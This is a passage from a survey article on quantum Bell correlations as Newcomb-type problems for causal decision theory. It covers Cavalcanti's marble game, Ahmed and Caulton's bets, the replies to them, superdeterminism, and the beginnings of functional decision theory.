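| Causal decision theory | Local hidden variable model |
|---|---|
| Alice uses P(K), not P(K given her act) | Statistical independence: λ is uncorrelated with the settings |
| K screens off her act from everything it cannot influence | Local causality: given λ, neither reading depends on the other detector's setting or reading |

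In Newcomb's problem, the formula gives the usual causal advice to take both boxes. The Being takes the place of the distant experimenter and has only one "setting", which is to fill the box if it predicts one-boxing. The probability of a full box is then the same whatever Alice does. In a Bell test, however, every model of this form obeys the CHSH inequality. If causal probabilities always have this form, they must obey the inequality too, even though the observed frequencies violate it.

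### The marble-boxes game

Cavalcanti first describes the game without mentioning quantum mechanics:

1. Alice, in Amsterdam, faces a long row of sealed, numbered boxes, each with a red button and a green button. When she presses one, the box releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and then stops working.
2. Bob, a game-show host in Brisbane, has a matching row. Alice's friend Charlie presses a button at random on each of Bob's boxes, at the same moment as Alice presses hers.
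3. For each pair of boxes with the same number, Bob multiplies the numbers on the two marbles. He averages these products separately for the four combinations of colours.
4. He then calculates F = ⟨red, red⟩ + ⟨red, green⟩ + ⟨green, red⟩ − ⟨green, green⟩, where each pair of brackets stands for an average and Alice's colour comes first.
5. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also decline to play and take home $1,000.

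F is the sum that appears in the CHSH inequality. If each box already contains a red and a green marble, and the marbles' numbers have nothing to do with which buttons people press, F should be at most 2, apart from chance variation. But Alice has often watched the show, and almost everyone who plays wins.

Bob's explanation is that all the boxes came from a single source, whose mechanism predicted which buttons Alice and Charlie would press and numbered the marbles accordingly. Each of the four averages then comes from marbles numbered for the combination of buttons actually pressed, so F could in principle be anything from −4 to 4. Nobody can learn a prediction and then press a different button, because opening a box destroys its marbles, and releasing one marble destroys the other.

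Alice follows CDT. She cannot influence numbers already on the marbles, so her credences about them are the same whichever buttons she is considering. They are also the same for every box, because the boxes all look alike to her. The four averages therefore come from a single distribution of marbles, and her expected value for F is at most 2. With enough boxes, she thinks chance is very unlikely to lift F above 2.8, so she values playing at almost nothing and takes the $1,000. An agent who follows EDT relies on the record of earlier players, values playing at nearly $1,000,000, and plays.

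In the laboratory version, the buttons are measurement settings and the numbers on the marbles are readings. With ideal entangled pairs, divided equally among the four combinations of settings, the standard deviation of F over N pairs is √(8/N). With about 90,000 pairs, the expected value of 2.828 is three standard deviations above the threshold of 2.8, so a player would win more than 99.8% of the time.

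Laboratories routinely exceed the limit of 2, but *Approaching the Tsirelson bound with a Sagnac source of polarization-entangled photons* (2020) describes getting close to 2.828 as a greater challenge. In *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment* (2015), Poh, Joshi and colleagues measured 2.82759 ± 0.00051 from about 33 million photon pairs, which would easily have won the million. Their detectors were only about 40% efficient, so they had to assume that the registered pairs were a fair sample. The loophole-free test at Delft gave 2.42, which would have lost. Bob could avoid this by lowering the line to, say, 2.2 and using more pairs, because the argument only needs a line clearly above 2.

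### Four accounts of the correlation

Few people believe in a source that predicts button presses. Cavalcanti therefore asks what a causal decision theorist should do under each of four accounts of real entangled particles:

| Account | Causal probabilities | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | Those of a local model, so F is at most 2 | Decline |
| Non-local causation | Those of quantum mechanics | Play |
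| Superdeterminism | Those of a local model, so F is at most 2 | Decline |
| Retrocausality | Those of quantum mechanics | Play |

CDT counts the correlation on both the non-local and the retrocausal account, because Alice's choice then influences either the distant reading or the particles' earlier state. One commenter in the forum discussion *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem* similarly says that agents who think the two particles share one wavefunction expect to win, whichever decision theory they follow.

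Superdeterminism has the same structure as Bob's story about the marbles, so Alice should ignore the correlation between her choices and the particles' state.

The verdict on acausal correlation is less secure. Cavalcanti reasons that people call the correlations acausal because they want to keep all causal influence within relativity's limits. If so, Alice's choice has no effect on the distant reading, and the causal probabilities "presumably" have the local form. But that form also requires the two readings to be independent of each other given K. He argues that if the distant reading depended on the near one, Alice could influence the distant reading by influencing the near one.

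But Alice controls the near setting, not the near reading. If the quantum state is the complete state of the pair, parameter independence holds and outcome independence fails. A believer in acausal correlations can therefore reject the formula while denying that Alice influences the distant reading. Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper, in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, call it unfair to impose this condition on CDT. Cavalcanti can answer that a complete dependency hypothesis should include any common cause and so leave no correlation between the readings. That answer relies on Reichenbach's principle, which a believer in acausal correlations rejects.

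Watching more games would not help Alice choose between the four accounts. They all predict the same frequencies, so by the ordinary rules of probability her credence in each would not change.

Physicists would not give her a clear answer either. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports a 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* with more than 1,100 responses. Of the respondents, 39% said action at a distance was real, and the rest were unsure or disagreed in various ways. Only 24% thought their favourite interpretation was correct, rather than adequate or useful. Superdeterminism has few supporters, so Alice's total credence in accounts on which she should decline depends mainly on whether acausal correlation is one of them.

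### How much credence is enough

Cavalcanti claims that Alice does not need to find any of these accounts likely. Let e be her total credence in the accounts that lead to a local model. Her expected value for F is then at most

2e + 2.828(1 − e)

This is below 2.828 for any e above zero. Cavalcanti concludes that Bob can always place the line between the two figures and use enough pairs for F to pass it almost every time. A causal decision theorist would then decline a game that players nearly always win.

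The calculation of the average is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the prize depends on the probability that F passes the line. Suppose that e is 0.01. The average is then at most 2.820, so Bob moves the line up to 2.825. With enough pairs, Alice thinks that F will almost certainly be no higher than about 2 if one of the troublesome accounts is true, and about 2.828 otherwise. Her causal probability of winning is therefore about 0.99, and

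U(play) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She compares this with the $1,000 for declining, and plays. She would decline only if e were above 0.999. If she had only checked whether her expected F was above the original threshold of 2.8, she would have declined whenever e was above 0.034.

The argument can be repaired by changing the price instead of the line. Suppose Alice must buy a ticket to play, and F is almost certain to pass the line by the quantum probabilities. EDT values the ticket at almost the whole prize, while CDT values it at (1 − e) times the prize. They disagree when the price is between those two amounts:

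| Credence e | Value of playing under CDT | Prices at which only EDT recommends playing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,000 to $1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | $990,000 | $990,000 to $1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | $999,900 | $999,900 to $1,000,000 |

If a ticket costs $995,000 and e is 0.01, Bob's expected result is a $5,000 profit according to EDT and a $5,000 loss according to CDT. Ahmed and Caulton set the price just below the prize in their bets for the same reason. Bob would also need enough pairs to keep the probability of an unlucky result well below e. Otherwise EDT, like CDT, would recommend refusing the expensive tickets.

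With the right price, any non-zero e makes the theories disagree, as Cavalcanti wanted. But a causal decision theorist can expect to miss out on at most e times the prize in one game, or $100 if e is 0.0001. Changing the price is also much more practical than moving the line. For an e of 0.001, Bob would have to put the line above 2.8276, almost exactly the value that Poh and colleagues measured.

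A referee asked Cavalcanti whether rational agents may ignore extremely unlikely hypotheses, since nobody refuses a cup of tea because drinking it might destroy the universe. Cavalcanti answers that people can usually ignore such hypotheses because considering them would not change the decision. For example, *not* drinking the tea might also destroy the universe, and the two possibilities cancel out. He adds that there is more reason to believe in superdeterminism than to believe that drinking tea would destroy the universe. A contributor to *Another problem with CDT, involving Bell's Theorem* doubts that the possibilities cancel, because one might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the other 10⁻³². Another contributor replies that someone who does not know which is more likely should treat them as equally likely.

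The ticket game does not depend on this dispute. A causal decision theorist who rounds a tiny e down to zero and buys the ticket gives up less than e times the prize, even by CDT's own standard. The dispute matters in practice only to someone with substantial credence in the troublesome accounts.

### Charlie's buttons

Ahmed and Caulton have a different objection, which applies even to someone who is certain that superdeterminism is true. CDT requires Alice to ignore the correlation between her own act and the state of the world. Charlie's choices are not her act, so for her they are part of the state of the world, and she may use them as evidence about the marbles. Cavalcanti's calculation treats both Alice's and Charlie's choices as acts and ignores both correlations. Ahmed and Caulton conclude that his argument is invalid.

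An example shows how much this matters. Suppose the source predicted only Charlie's buttons, and numbered the marbles as follows:

- Where Charlie was going to press red, each of Alice's marbles has an 85.4% chance of matching Charlie's red one.
- Where Charlie was going to press green, Alice's red marble has an 85.4% chance of matching Charlie's green one, and her green marble has an 85.4% chance of differing from it.

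Three of the averages are then 0.707 and the fourth is −0.707, so F is 2.828. The marbles are uncorrelated with Alice's choices, so CDT gives her no reason to ignore these averages, and she plays. A causal decision theorist who believes in this kind of superdeterminism therefore does not bet against quantum mechanics. Cavalcanti's limit of 2 would apply if the source had predicted only Alice's buttons.

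One way to repair the game is to have Alice herself choose the settings at both ends, as the agent does in Ahmed and Caulton's bets. Leaving the choice to random-number generators that she cannot influence, as experimenters usually do, would not work, because their output, like Charlie's choices, would be part of the state of the world. Her only act would then be to enter the game, and CDT would let her rely on the usual frequencies.

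Another weak point is the assumption that Alice has the same credences about every box. This is reasonable while she has no idea which buttons she will press. But she may have decided to press red on the odd-numbered boxes and green on the even-numbered ones. If she trusts the source's predictions, she then expects the marbles in the odd-numbered boxes to suit red and those in the even-numbered boxes to suit green. Holding these credences fixed, as CDT requires, she expects F to be about 2.828 if she carries out her plan, so playing is worth nearly $1,000,000 to her. If she has instead decided to decline, she has no reason to think that the marbles suit any particular plan, so the option she has chosen again looks better.

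Cavalcanti compares the game with a version of Newcomb's problem that has a million closed boxes and an open box containing $1,000. Alice takes one closed box, and may take the open box as well. If the Being predicted that she would leave the open box, it put $1,000,000 in the closed box it expected her to choose. Otherwise it put the money in a randomly chosen closed box. Cavalcanti says CDT values a closed box at $1, because it has one chance in a million of containing the money. This valuation also assumes that Alice has no idea which box she will pick.

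In that problem the assumption does not affect CDT's advice, because the open box adds $1,000 whatever is in the closed one. In the marble game it does, because neither option is better in every state:

| | The marbles suit her plan | The marbles do not suit her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Play | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Decline | $1,000 | $1,000 |

CDT therefore recommends playing if Alice's credence that the marbles suit her plan is above 0.001. Cavalcanti gets the verdict he wants only if the causal decision theorist has not yet formed a plan or does not treat the plan as evidence about the marbles.

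### Accepting the loss

A causal decision theorist who still thinks that CDT recommends declining can accept that recommendation. Cavalcanti suggests that such a person could repeat Lewis's reply about Newcomb's problem, that the riches were reserved for the irrational. The reply is harder to defend here. In Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer who finds the million would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But a winner of the marble game would have received $999,000 less by declining, even with the marbles held fixed, because they suited the buttons that the winner pressed.

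Cavalcanti points out that accepting the loss would also have a strange consequence for physics, because people who agree about every experimental result would place different bets if they disagreed about causes. If a ticket offered a chance at a $1,000,000 prize, someone who follows CDT and refuses to pay more than $900,000 would reveal a credence of 0.1 in the troublesome accounts. Experiments could not show whether that credence was too high, although a series of refused tickets would show how much money the agent had missed out on because of it. According to Cavalcanti, either CDT is wrong or interpretations that make the same predictions can require different behaviour.

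### Why the hidden variables must stay hidden

A Newcomb-type problem needs an agent who does not know the factors behind the prediction. Otherwise the agent could do the opposite of what the Being predicted. Cavalcanti notes that this takes no special kind of free will, because a simple computer program could read the prediction and do the opposite. In the usual examples the agent's ignorance seems accidental, since Fred could take a genetic test and a friend could look inside box 2.

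In the quantum game, the agent's ignorance of the hidden variables would follow from physics. An agent who knew them could signal faster than light, just as someone who could see the hidden coin could, and such signals might create inconsistent causal loops. Cavalcanti infers that if hidden variables exist, nobody can know them even in principle. He expects any real Newcomb-type problem to resemble a Bell test more than the smoking-gene case.

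This also protects the game from the tickle defence. Alice cannot learn the particles' hidden state by examining her own desires, whereas Fred might learn about his gene by noticing a craving. The protection requires a hidden state correlated with her choice. If the correlations are acausal and the quantum state is complete, there is nothing further for Alice to know, and the case against CDT has to depend on what CDT allows her to believe about uncaused correlations.

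## The stronger quantum argument against causal decision theory, and the replies (2014 to 2021)

In Cavalcanti's game, two people choose the settings, so a causal decision theorist can treat the other person's choices as evidence. *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* avoids this problem by letting one player set both detectors. Ahmed and Caulton also make each bet depend on a single run of Mermin's device. Its lamps always flash the same colour when the two switches are in the same position, and match a quarter of the time when the positions differ. Ahmed gives the same argument in chapter 6 of his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which defends EDT.

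People disagree about what to do in Newcomb's problem, but almost everyone would bet in line with frequencies that laboratories have measured many times. If CDT recommends betting against those frequencies, that recommendation is harder for its defenders to accept than two-boxing.

### Three correlations without a causal link

Ahmed and Caulton distinguish eight hypotheses about the entangled pair and argue that CDT conflicts with both EDT and the observed frequencies under three of them. Each of the three contradicts one of the assumptions behind Bell's inequality. Each also has a rival that contradicts the same assumption but explains the correlation by an influence.

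| Hypothesis | Assumption it rejects | What is correlated | Causal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Statistical independence | The settings and the particles' earlier state | The settings influence the earlier state |
| B2 | Outcome independence | The two readings | One reading influences the other |
| C2 | Parameter independence | The setting at one detector and the reading at the other | The setting influences the distant reading |

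A2 is broader than the word "acausal" suggests. According to a footnote, the particles' earlier state may cause the player's choice, share a common cause with it, or merely be correlated with it. A2 requires only that the choice does not influence the earlier state, so it includes ordinary superdeterminism. Someone who believes in such hidden states but rejects A2 must hold that experimenters can affect the past. Ahmed and Caulton think that anyone who has accepted the hidden states would be "straining at a gnat" to reject A2 in favour of that view.

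On B2, each setting can influence the reading at its own detector, but there is no causal connection between the detectors, whether direct, backwards in time or through a common cause. On C2, as in the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the distant reading depends on the near setting once the complete state is given, but on C2 this dependence is a regularity without causation.

Ahmed and Caulton concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation leads to the conflict. If every possible reading occurs in some branch of the world, the player both wins and loses the bet. Ahmed finds it hard to see what any decision theory should recommend in such a case, because it is unclear whether the weights physicists attach to branches should be treated as measures of ordinary uncertainty.

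### A ticket that always wins

In the first bet, both switches are in position 3. A ticket costs z dollars and pays $1 if the lamps match, meaning that they flash the same colour. In these positions they always match, so the evidential value of buying is

V(buy) = 1 − z

EDT recommends buying at any price below $1. For CDT, let x be the player's credence that the lamps would match if she bought the ticket. Then

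U(buy) = x(1 − z) + (1 − x)(−z) = x − z

If x is 1, both theories give the same answer. If x is lower, under CDT she should refuse the ticket at any price between x dollars and $1. For example, she might treat the lamps as two separate coin tosses because neither affects the other. Then x is 0.5, and she turns down a 90-cent ticket that is certain to pay $1.

A causal decision theorist can set x at 1 because of the experimental record. (No amount of evidence brings a credence all the way to 1, as Koberinski and colleagues note, but it can come very close.) Schwarz reports in a 2021 blog post, *Betting on collapse (EDC, ch.6)*, that Ahmed puts little weight on the first bet because this reply is available. The bet's main use is to make a causal decision theorist choose between putting x below 1, and losing out on the ticket, and putting it at 1, and facing the second bet.

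### Choosing two different positions

The player now picks one of three pairs of positions, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, and sets the switches accordingly. She then chooses between two free bets. "Same" pays $2 if the lamps match, and "different" pays $1 if they do not. By the observed frequencies, whichever pair she picks,

- V(same) = 0.25 × 2 = 0.50
- V(different) = 0.75 × 1 = 0.75

EDT therefore recommends "different".

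On hypothesis A2, the particles already carry one of the eight sets of instructions, and the player's choice cannot change which one. Under every set, as before, the lamps would match for at least one pair of different positions. CDT requires her to hold her credences about the instructions fixed while she compares her options. If p₁₂, p₁₃ and p₂₃ are the resulting probabilities that the lamps would match for each pair, then

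p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ ≥ 1

The observed frequencies add up to only 0.75. If A2 is true, this is because the instructions tend to suit whichever pair people choose. Under causal decision theory, the agent should ignore that correlation.

Let M be the largest of the three probabilities and m the smallest. The remaining one is at most M, so

2M + m ≥ 1, which means that 2M ≥ 1 − m

The left side of the last inequality is the value of the best "same" bet, and the right side is the value of the best "different" bet. Whatever the player believes about the instructions, CDT rates some "same" bet at least as highly as every "different" bet. Some examples:

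| p₁₂, p₁₃, p₂₃ | Best "same" bet | Best "different" bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | $1.20 | $0.60 |

The first row is a tie, so CDT permits either bet. Raising the prize for "same" to $2.50 breaks every tie in favour of "same". At the observed frequencies, however, that bet is still worth only 62.5 cents, compared with 75 cents for the other bet.

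Ahmed and Caulton assume that probabilities cannot be negative, an assumption a few quantum theorists have questioned. If the probability that all three colours are the same were −1/8, and the probability of each of the other three patterns were 3/8, every pair would match a quarter of the time.

There are no instructions on B2, so the argument needs another route to the same inequality. Each dependency hypothesis now specifies the chance of each reading for each setting, and Ahmed and Caulton impose three conditions on these chances:

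1. Once the settings are given, the choice between "same" and "different" makes no difference to the readings. One can guarantee this by having the player choose her bet after the run is over but before she sees the lamps.
2. Given both settings, the chance of either reading is independent of the other reading.
3. The chance of each reading is independent of the setting at the other detector.

Suppose that both switches are in position 1, and that the chance of red is r at the near lamp and s at the distant one. By the second condition, the chance that the lamps match is

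rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)

The probability that the lamps match is 0.5 if both are as likely to flash red as green, and it is 1 only if r and s are both 1 or both 0. A player who is certain that the lamps match when their positions are the same must therefore think that each lamp is certain to flash a particular colour in each position, even if she doesn't know which. Each dependency hypothesis then works like a set of instructions, although the particles carry none, and the same inequality follows. Ahmed and Caulton say that the argument also applies to C2.

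Ahmed publicly challenged any defender of CDT to play this game for money if they accept that the detectors are causally independent. If the defender chose "same" and Ahmed chose "different", Ahmed would gain an average of 25 cents each time both had played.

### Any credence above zero

Few people are certain of A2, B2 or C2. Let e be the player's total credence in the three hypotheses, and suppose that everything else she believes leads to the quantum frequencies. If the three hypotheses give her a credence x below 1 that the lamps would match in equal positions, the ticket is worth

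U(buy) = (1 − e) + ex − z

She refuses the ticket at any price above 1 − e(1 − x). If e is 0.01 and x is 0.5, she would refuse a ticket priced between 99.5 cents and $1. However small e is, there is always a price at which the theories recommend different choices.

If x is 1, one has to vary the second bet instead. Given the observed frequencies, "different" is the better bet as long as the prize for "same" is below $3, because a quarter of $3 is 75 cents. With credence e in the three hypotheses, the three probabilities of a match add up to at least 0.75 + 0.25e. The least favourable case for the argument is when all three probabilities are equal. Even then, some "same" bet is at least as good as every "different" bet once its prize reaches (9 − e)/(3 + e) dollars.

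| Credence e | Prize at which CDT is sure to permit "same" | Average loss at that prize, by the observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | 25 cents |
| 0.5 | $2.43 | 14 cents |
| 0.1 | $2.87 | 3.2 cents |
| 0.01 | $2.99 | 0.3 cents |

As in Cavalcanti's game, a small credence is enough for the two theories to disagree, but then little is at stake. Ahmed and Caulton object on principle. They think there is strong reason to reject any theory of rational choice that ever recommends a bet that loses according to well-tested frequencies.

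### What a causal decision theorist may count

Koberinski and colleagues replied in 2017 that CDT gives no such recommendation. They think Ahmed reads too much into the theory's name, which Lewis popularized and which Gibbard and Harper did not use in their 1978 paper. Each counterfactual credence in Gibbard and Harper's formula should equal what the agent takes to be the outcome's chance given the act. The best guide to the chances in a Bell test is quantum mechanics or, for anyone who distrusts it, the experimental record. Both put the chance of a match in positions 1 and 2 at a quarter, so CDT values "different" at 75 cents, as EDT does.

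This reply works only if CDT can use laws that have no causal explanation. Koberinski and colleagues accept this. They hold that decision theorists spoke of causes because causes were the most reliable sign that one thing depends on another, and that entangled particles show that nature also contains other kinds of dependence.

They also argue that the three conditions contradict the hypotheses they are meant to apply to. B2 and C2 are the hypotheses that outcome independence and parameter independence fail, respectively, but the second condition restores the former and the third restores the latter. Together the conditions imply a Bell inequality, so an evidential decision theorist who accepted them would bet against the frequencies too.

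A causal decision theorist who bets that both touring actors are ill tonight will use the true probability of 7.3%, although neither illness causes the other. CDT does not tell agents to treat two events outside their influence as independent of each other. Ahmed and Caulton, like Cavalcanti, could answer that a full dependency hypothesis should include the common cause, but believers in B2 deny that every correlation has a common cause that screens it off.

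Ahmed wants the chance of an outcome, conditional on an act, to measure how far the act helps to cause the outcome. Schwarz makes the related point that perhaps no coherent notion of chance does this. Suppose that both switches are in position 3 and the run is over, but nobody has told the player the result. She can buy a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the lamps matched. Buying it has no influence on the lamps. If this lack of influence made the chance of a match one half given that she buys, it would also make it one half given that she refuses, and so one half overall. But the lamps have already flashed the same colour, as they had to, so the probability of a match is 1. An act that has no influence on an event leaves the event's probability unchanged, so it is still 1 given that she buys.

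Schwarz proposes asking what the chance of a match would be if the player took each available action. In theories where measurement makes the pair's joint state collapse at random into a definite result, that chance is 1 for the first bet and 1/4 for the second, and CDT gives the intuitive verdict on both.

This settles the first bet, but the second needs a little more argument because the player also chooses the settings. Koberinski and colleagues say that her acts are neither causally nor evidentially relevant to the results. That is true of her choice between "same" and "different" once the switches are set, but it is too strong for her choice of settings, since moving one switch from position 2 to position 1 can raise the chance of a match from a quarter to 1. Someone who accepts B2 thinks this happens without any causal connection between the two ends. But the player can bring about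 the higher rate of matching whenever she likes, so it is hard to see why a theory about what acts bring about should disregard it.

Ahmed's chapter shows that CDT's advice here depends on how causation is defined. Lewis defined causation by what would have happened otherwise. The readings are plausibly causally connected on that definition, and if they are, CDT agrees with EDT. Hausman's and Woodward's definitions imply that the readings are not causally connected, and Skyrms's account leaves the question open. A causal decision theorist who cares about results can avoid this dispute by asking directly what would happen under each option.

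*Taming Entanglement* (Price and Wharton 2025) suggests how a correlation could support such "would" statements without an influence between the detectors. It proposes that Bell correlations come from selection, like the correlation between the two possible causes of a baby's low weight in Stern's example. On this proposal, by preparing the particles in a particular state, the experimenter selects some possible histories from a larger set in which the readings are uncorrelated. Correlations due to selection usually don't support claims about what would have happened otherwise, because if things had gone differently, the case might not have been selected. Price and Wharton argue that Bell correlations do support the counterfactuals that Gibbard and Harper's formula requires, because the experimenter makes the selection before the measurements.

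### Chances that vary from run to run

Ahmed and Caulton anticipated the objection that their conditions imply a Bell inequality. They answered in a footnote that the conditions do not contradict quantum mechanics if the chances are for single runs and vary between runs. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is correlated with a full box in the long run. But on any particular occasion, the chance that the box is full does not depend on what the player does, because the Being has already filled it or left it empty. CDT uses this single-case chance when it recommends taking both boxes. Ahmed and Caulton think it should use the same kind of chance for the particles, even if the result differs from the long-run frequencies.

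Koberinski and colleagues reply that Bell's theorem allows for this variation. The hidden state λ can differ from run to run, and a set of instructions is the extreme case in which every chance is 0 or 1. If the settings are independent of the variation, the runs with each pair of settings are a fair sample of all the runs, so the long-run frequencies will be close to the average of the single-case chances. That average must satisfy the inequality if the chances on every run do. If letting the chances vary could avoid this result, there would have been little point in testing Bell inequalities.

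The rejoinder succeeds against the footnote as a defence of the argument from B2. If the chances on every run worked like one of the eight sets of instructions, and the pair of positions were independent of which set it was, the lamps would match too often in different positions. The single-case chances can fit the laboratory record only if they are correlated with the settings, so that chances favouring a match are rarer for whichever pair the player is going to choose. The boxes work this way, since the Being fills them more often for one-boxers, but for the particles such a correlation would violate statistical independence. The footnote's defence therefore works only by turning B2 into A2, and the same goes for C2.

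### Superdeterminism after the replies

Neither reply defeats A2 as easily. Schwarz takes the chances from theories in which nothing settles the readings before the measurement, whereas a superdeterminist believes that something does. Koberinski and colleagues object that the instructions are "noncontextual" (they fix the answer to each measurement regardless of what else anyone measures) and that the Bell–Kochen–Specker theorem rules out theories with such instructions. But a source whose instructions are correlated with the later switch positions can reproduce all the device's statistics with the eight ordinary sets of instructions. For example, when the switches will be in positions 1 and 2, a quarter of the time it sends particles whose instructions for those positions match.

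For someone who is certain of A2, the choice of positions is evidence about instructions that it does not influence, and EDT and CDT recommend different choices. The second bet is therefore a Newcomb-type problem. Unlike Newcomb's original problem, it has no dominant option. For example, if the instructions are RRG, "same" wins $2 with positions 1 and 2 but nothing with either other pair.

CDT's advice is also unstable. Suppose the player settles on positions 1 and 3 and the "same" bet. If she trusts the correlation, she expects the instructions to make those positions match only a quarter of the time, so her bet is worth 50 cents. The three pairs' probabilities of matching must still add up to at least 1, so one of the other pairs has a probability of at least 3/8, and "same" seems to be worth at least 75 cents there. If she switches to that pair, its probability drops to a quarter too.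 She is like the man in Damascus, who expects Death to be in whichever city he chooses.

If she let a machine pick the positions, she could rely on the usual frequencies under CDT, as in Cavalcanti's game, and expect 75 cents from "different". If she thinks each of the three pairs has a 1/3 chance of matching, her own best choice is worth only 67 cents under CDT. She should then pay up to 8 cents for a machine to make a choice that she could make herself for free, whereas an agent following EDT would pay nothing.

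How much credence A2 deserves depends partly on what superdeterminists believe. *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026) distinguishes superdeterminism from its rivals by the direction of dependence. If the hidden variables determine the settings, as in superdeterminism, a causal decision theorist should bet "same". If the settings constrain the hidden variables, they should bet "different". But not everyone who uses the term "superdeterminism" clearly has the first direction in mind. *Superdeterminism* (2020), a supporter's guide to the subject, describes the settings as part of what determines how the prepared state develops. Read literally, this means that choosing a setting influences the result, so CDT's recommendation fits the quantum frequencies.

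*Statistical independence and superdeterminism* sorts such theories into three groups: those with finely tuned initial conditions, those on which the correlation is a fluke, and those whose laws exclude certain combinations of settings and hidden states. If the correlation so far were a fluke, the player would have no reason to expect it on the next run, so EDT and CDT would not disagree about the bets. The theories with excluding laws raise a deeper problem. In an ordinary deterministic world, an experimenter would have chosen a different setting if she had wanted to. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) points out that excluding laws can make it impossible for her even to have wanted a different setting. CDT asks the player to hold the instructions fixed and suppose that she picks another pair of positions, but on these theories that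 combination may be impossible.

In Ahmed's book, a case called Betting on the Past raises the same difficulty without any physics. Weirich's (2015) review of the book, also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, gives the payoffs. Alice is confident that her choice is free but determined. P is the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
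|---|---|---|
| First bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Alice cannot influence the past, and the first bet is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1. If she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. Weirich defends CDT by replying that if Alice takes the first bet, P is false, so she would have lost even more by taking the second. He compares her with someone facing an infallible Being. The comparison is fair, but the reply is harder to accept here than when the Being is right 99% of the time, because some people do then take both boxes and find the million, while nobody whose choice is determined can take the second bet when P is false.

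*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) describes growing pressure to give up either CDT or the idea that rational agents can face choices while taking determinism seriously. Adam Elga sharpened the difficulty in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*. Someone who cares only about telling the truth, and is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true, should presumably say so when asked. According to CDT, someone facing Newcomb's problem should take both boxes. Many existing decision theories cannot require both answers. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends CDT by treating the laws of nature as predictors and using the fact that CDT's advice changes as an agent becomes surer of what she will do.

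In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment accepts that Ahmed's cases count against CDT and that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT. He judges an option by what happens in the *possible* worlds where the agent takes it and everything her decision does not affect is as it actually is. If the past determines her choice, no possible world combines that past with a different choice. In the published version, *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023), whether the agent should follow EDT or CDT depends on her beliefs about whether the unaffected facts determine her act. A superdeterminist could then bet "different", while someone who thinks her choice of boxes is still open takes both. The drawback is that a player who is sure that the past determines her choice of boxes should apparently follow EDT and take only one.

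### Keeping both boxes

Ahmed and Caulton accept one-boxing, which they say is better for essentially the same statistical reason that betting "different" is better than betting "same". Koberinski and colleagues want to bet "different" and still take both boxes, so they need a reason to distinguish between the two correlations.

Their own example is a small version of Newcomb's problem. An open box contains $50, and a closed one contains $1,000 or nothing, depending on the result of a personality test that the player took two days ago. If the tester is right 60% of the time about each kind of player, then

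- V(closed box only) = 0.6 × 1,000 = $600
- V(both boxes) = 0.4 × 1,050 + 0.6 × 50 = $450

EDT recommends taking only the closed box. Koberinski and colleagues take both, because leaving the $50 cannot increase the chance that the closed box is full. But the tester's success is also no accident, since people's characters affect both their answers and their later choices, presumably in accordance with the laws of nature. If CDT counted every lawlike dependency, it would have to count this one, and it would no longer differ from EDT.

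One way to separate the two cases is to use only chances at the time of the choice. The tester filled the closed box two days ago or left it empty, so the chance that it is full is now 1 or 0 whatever the player does. On B2, nothing settles before the measurement whether the lamps will match, so the chance that they will is a quarter, not 1 or 0. Another way is to use the coin test from the discussion of interventions. Choosing by coin toss would break the link between the player's act and the tester's prediction, but not the correlation between the lamps. Either rule lets a causal decision theorist who believes in B2 bet "different" and take both boxes.

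On A2 the two rules disagree. The instructions are as settled as the contents of the closed box, so under the rule about present chances the player should ignore their correlation with her choice and bet "same". But a superdeterminist believes that coin tosses are correlated with the instructions too, so the correlation remains even when a coin decides her choice, and under the coin test she should bet "different". Most causal decision theorists have never had to say which rule they follow, since the two give the same answer in the cases about boxes, genes and exams.

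## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of a procedure (2010 to 2026)

Functional decision theory (FDT) takes a correlation into account if the distant event depends on the same decision procedure as the agent's act, even if no cause connects the two. An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in Fred's position, a combination that Gibbard and Harper thought no rational agent could consistently choose.

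### From timeless to functional decision theory

Functional decision theory grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies an act for every observation it might make, and evaluates the policy using the credences it had before observing anything. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published *Timeless Decision Theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the abstract computation it runs.

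Yudkowsky argued that Newcomb's problem and the smoking case differ in a way that should affect the choice. A follower of CDT would sign a binding contract to take only box 2 if she could do so before the Being makes its prediction, but she would refuse a binding contract never to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, combined these ideas into one rule. A philosophy journal rejected the paper, and one of the referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Levinstein and Soares (2020) then published *Cheating Death in Damascus* in a leading journal, presenting FDT as a way to fix the faults of both older theories. Few philosophers have accepted FDT. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), says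 that no academic decision theorist accepts it, not even Levinstein.

### Subjunctive dependence

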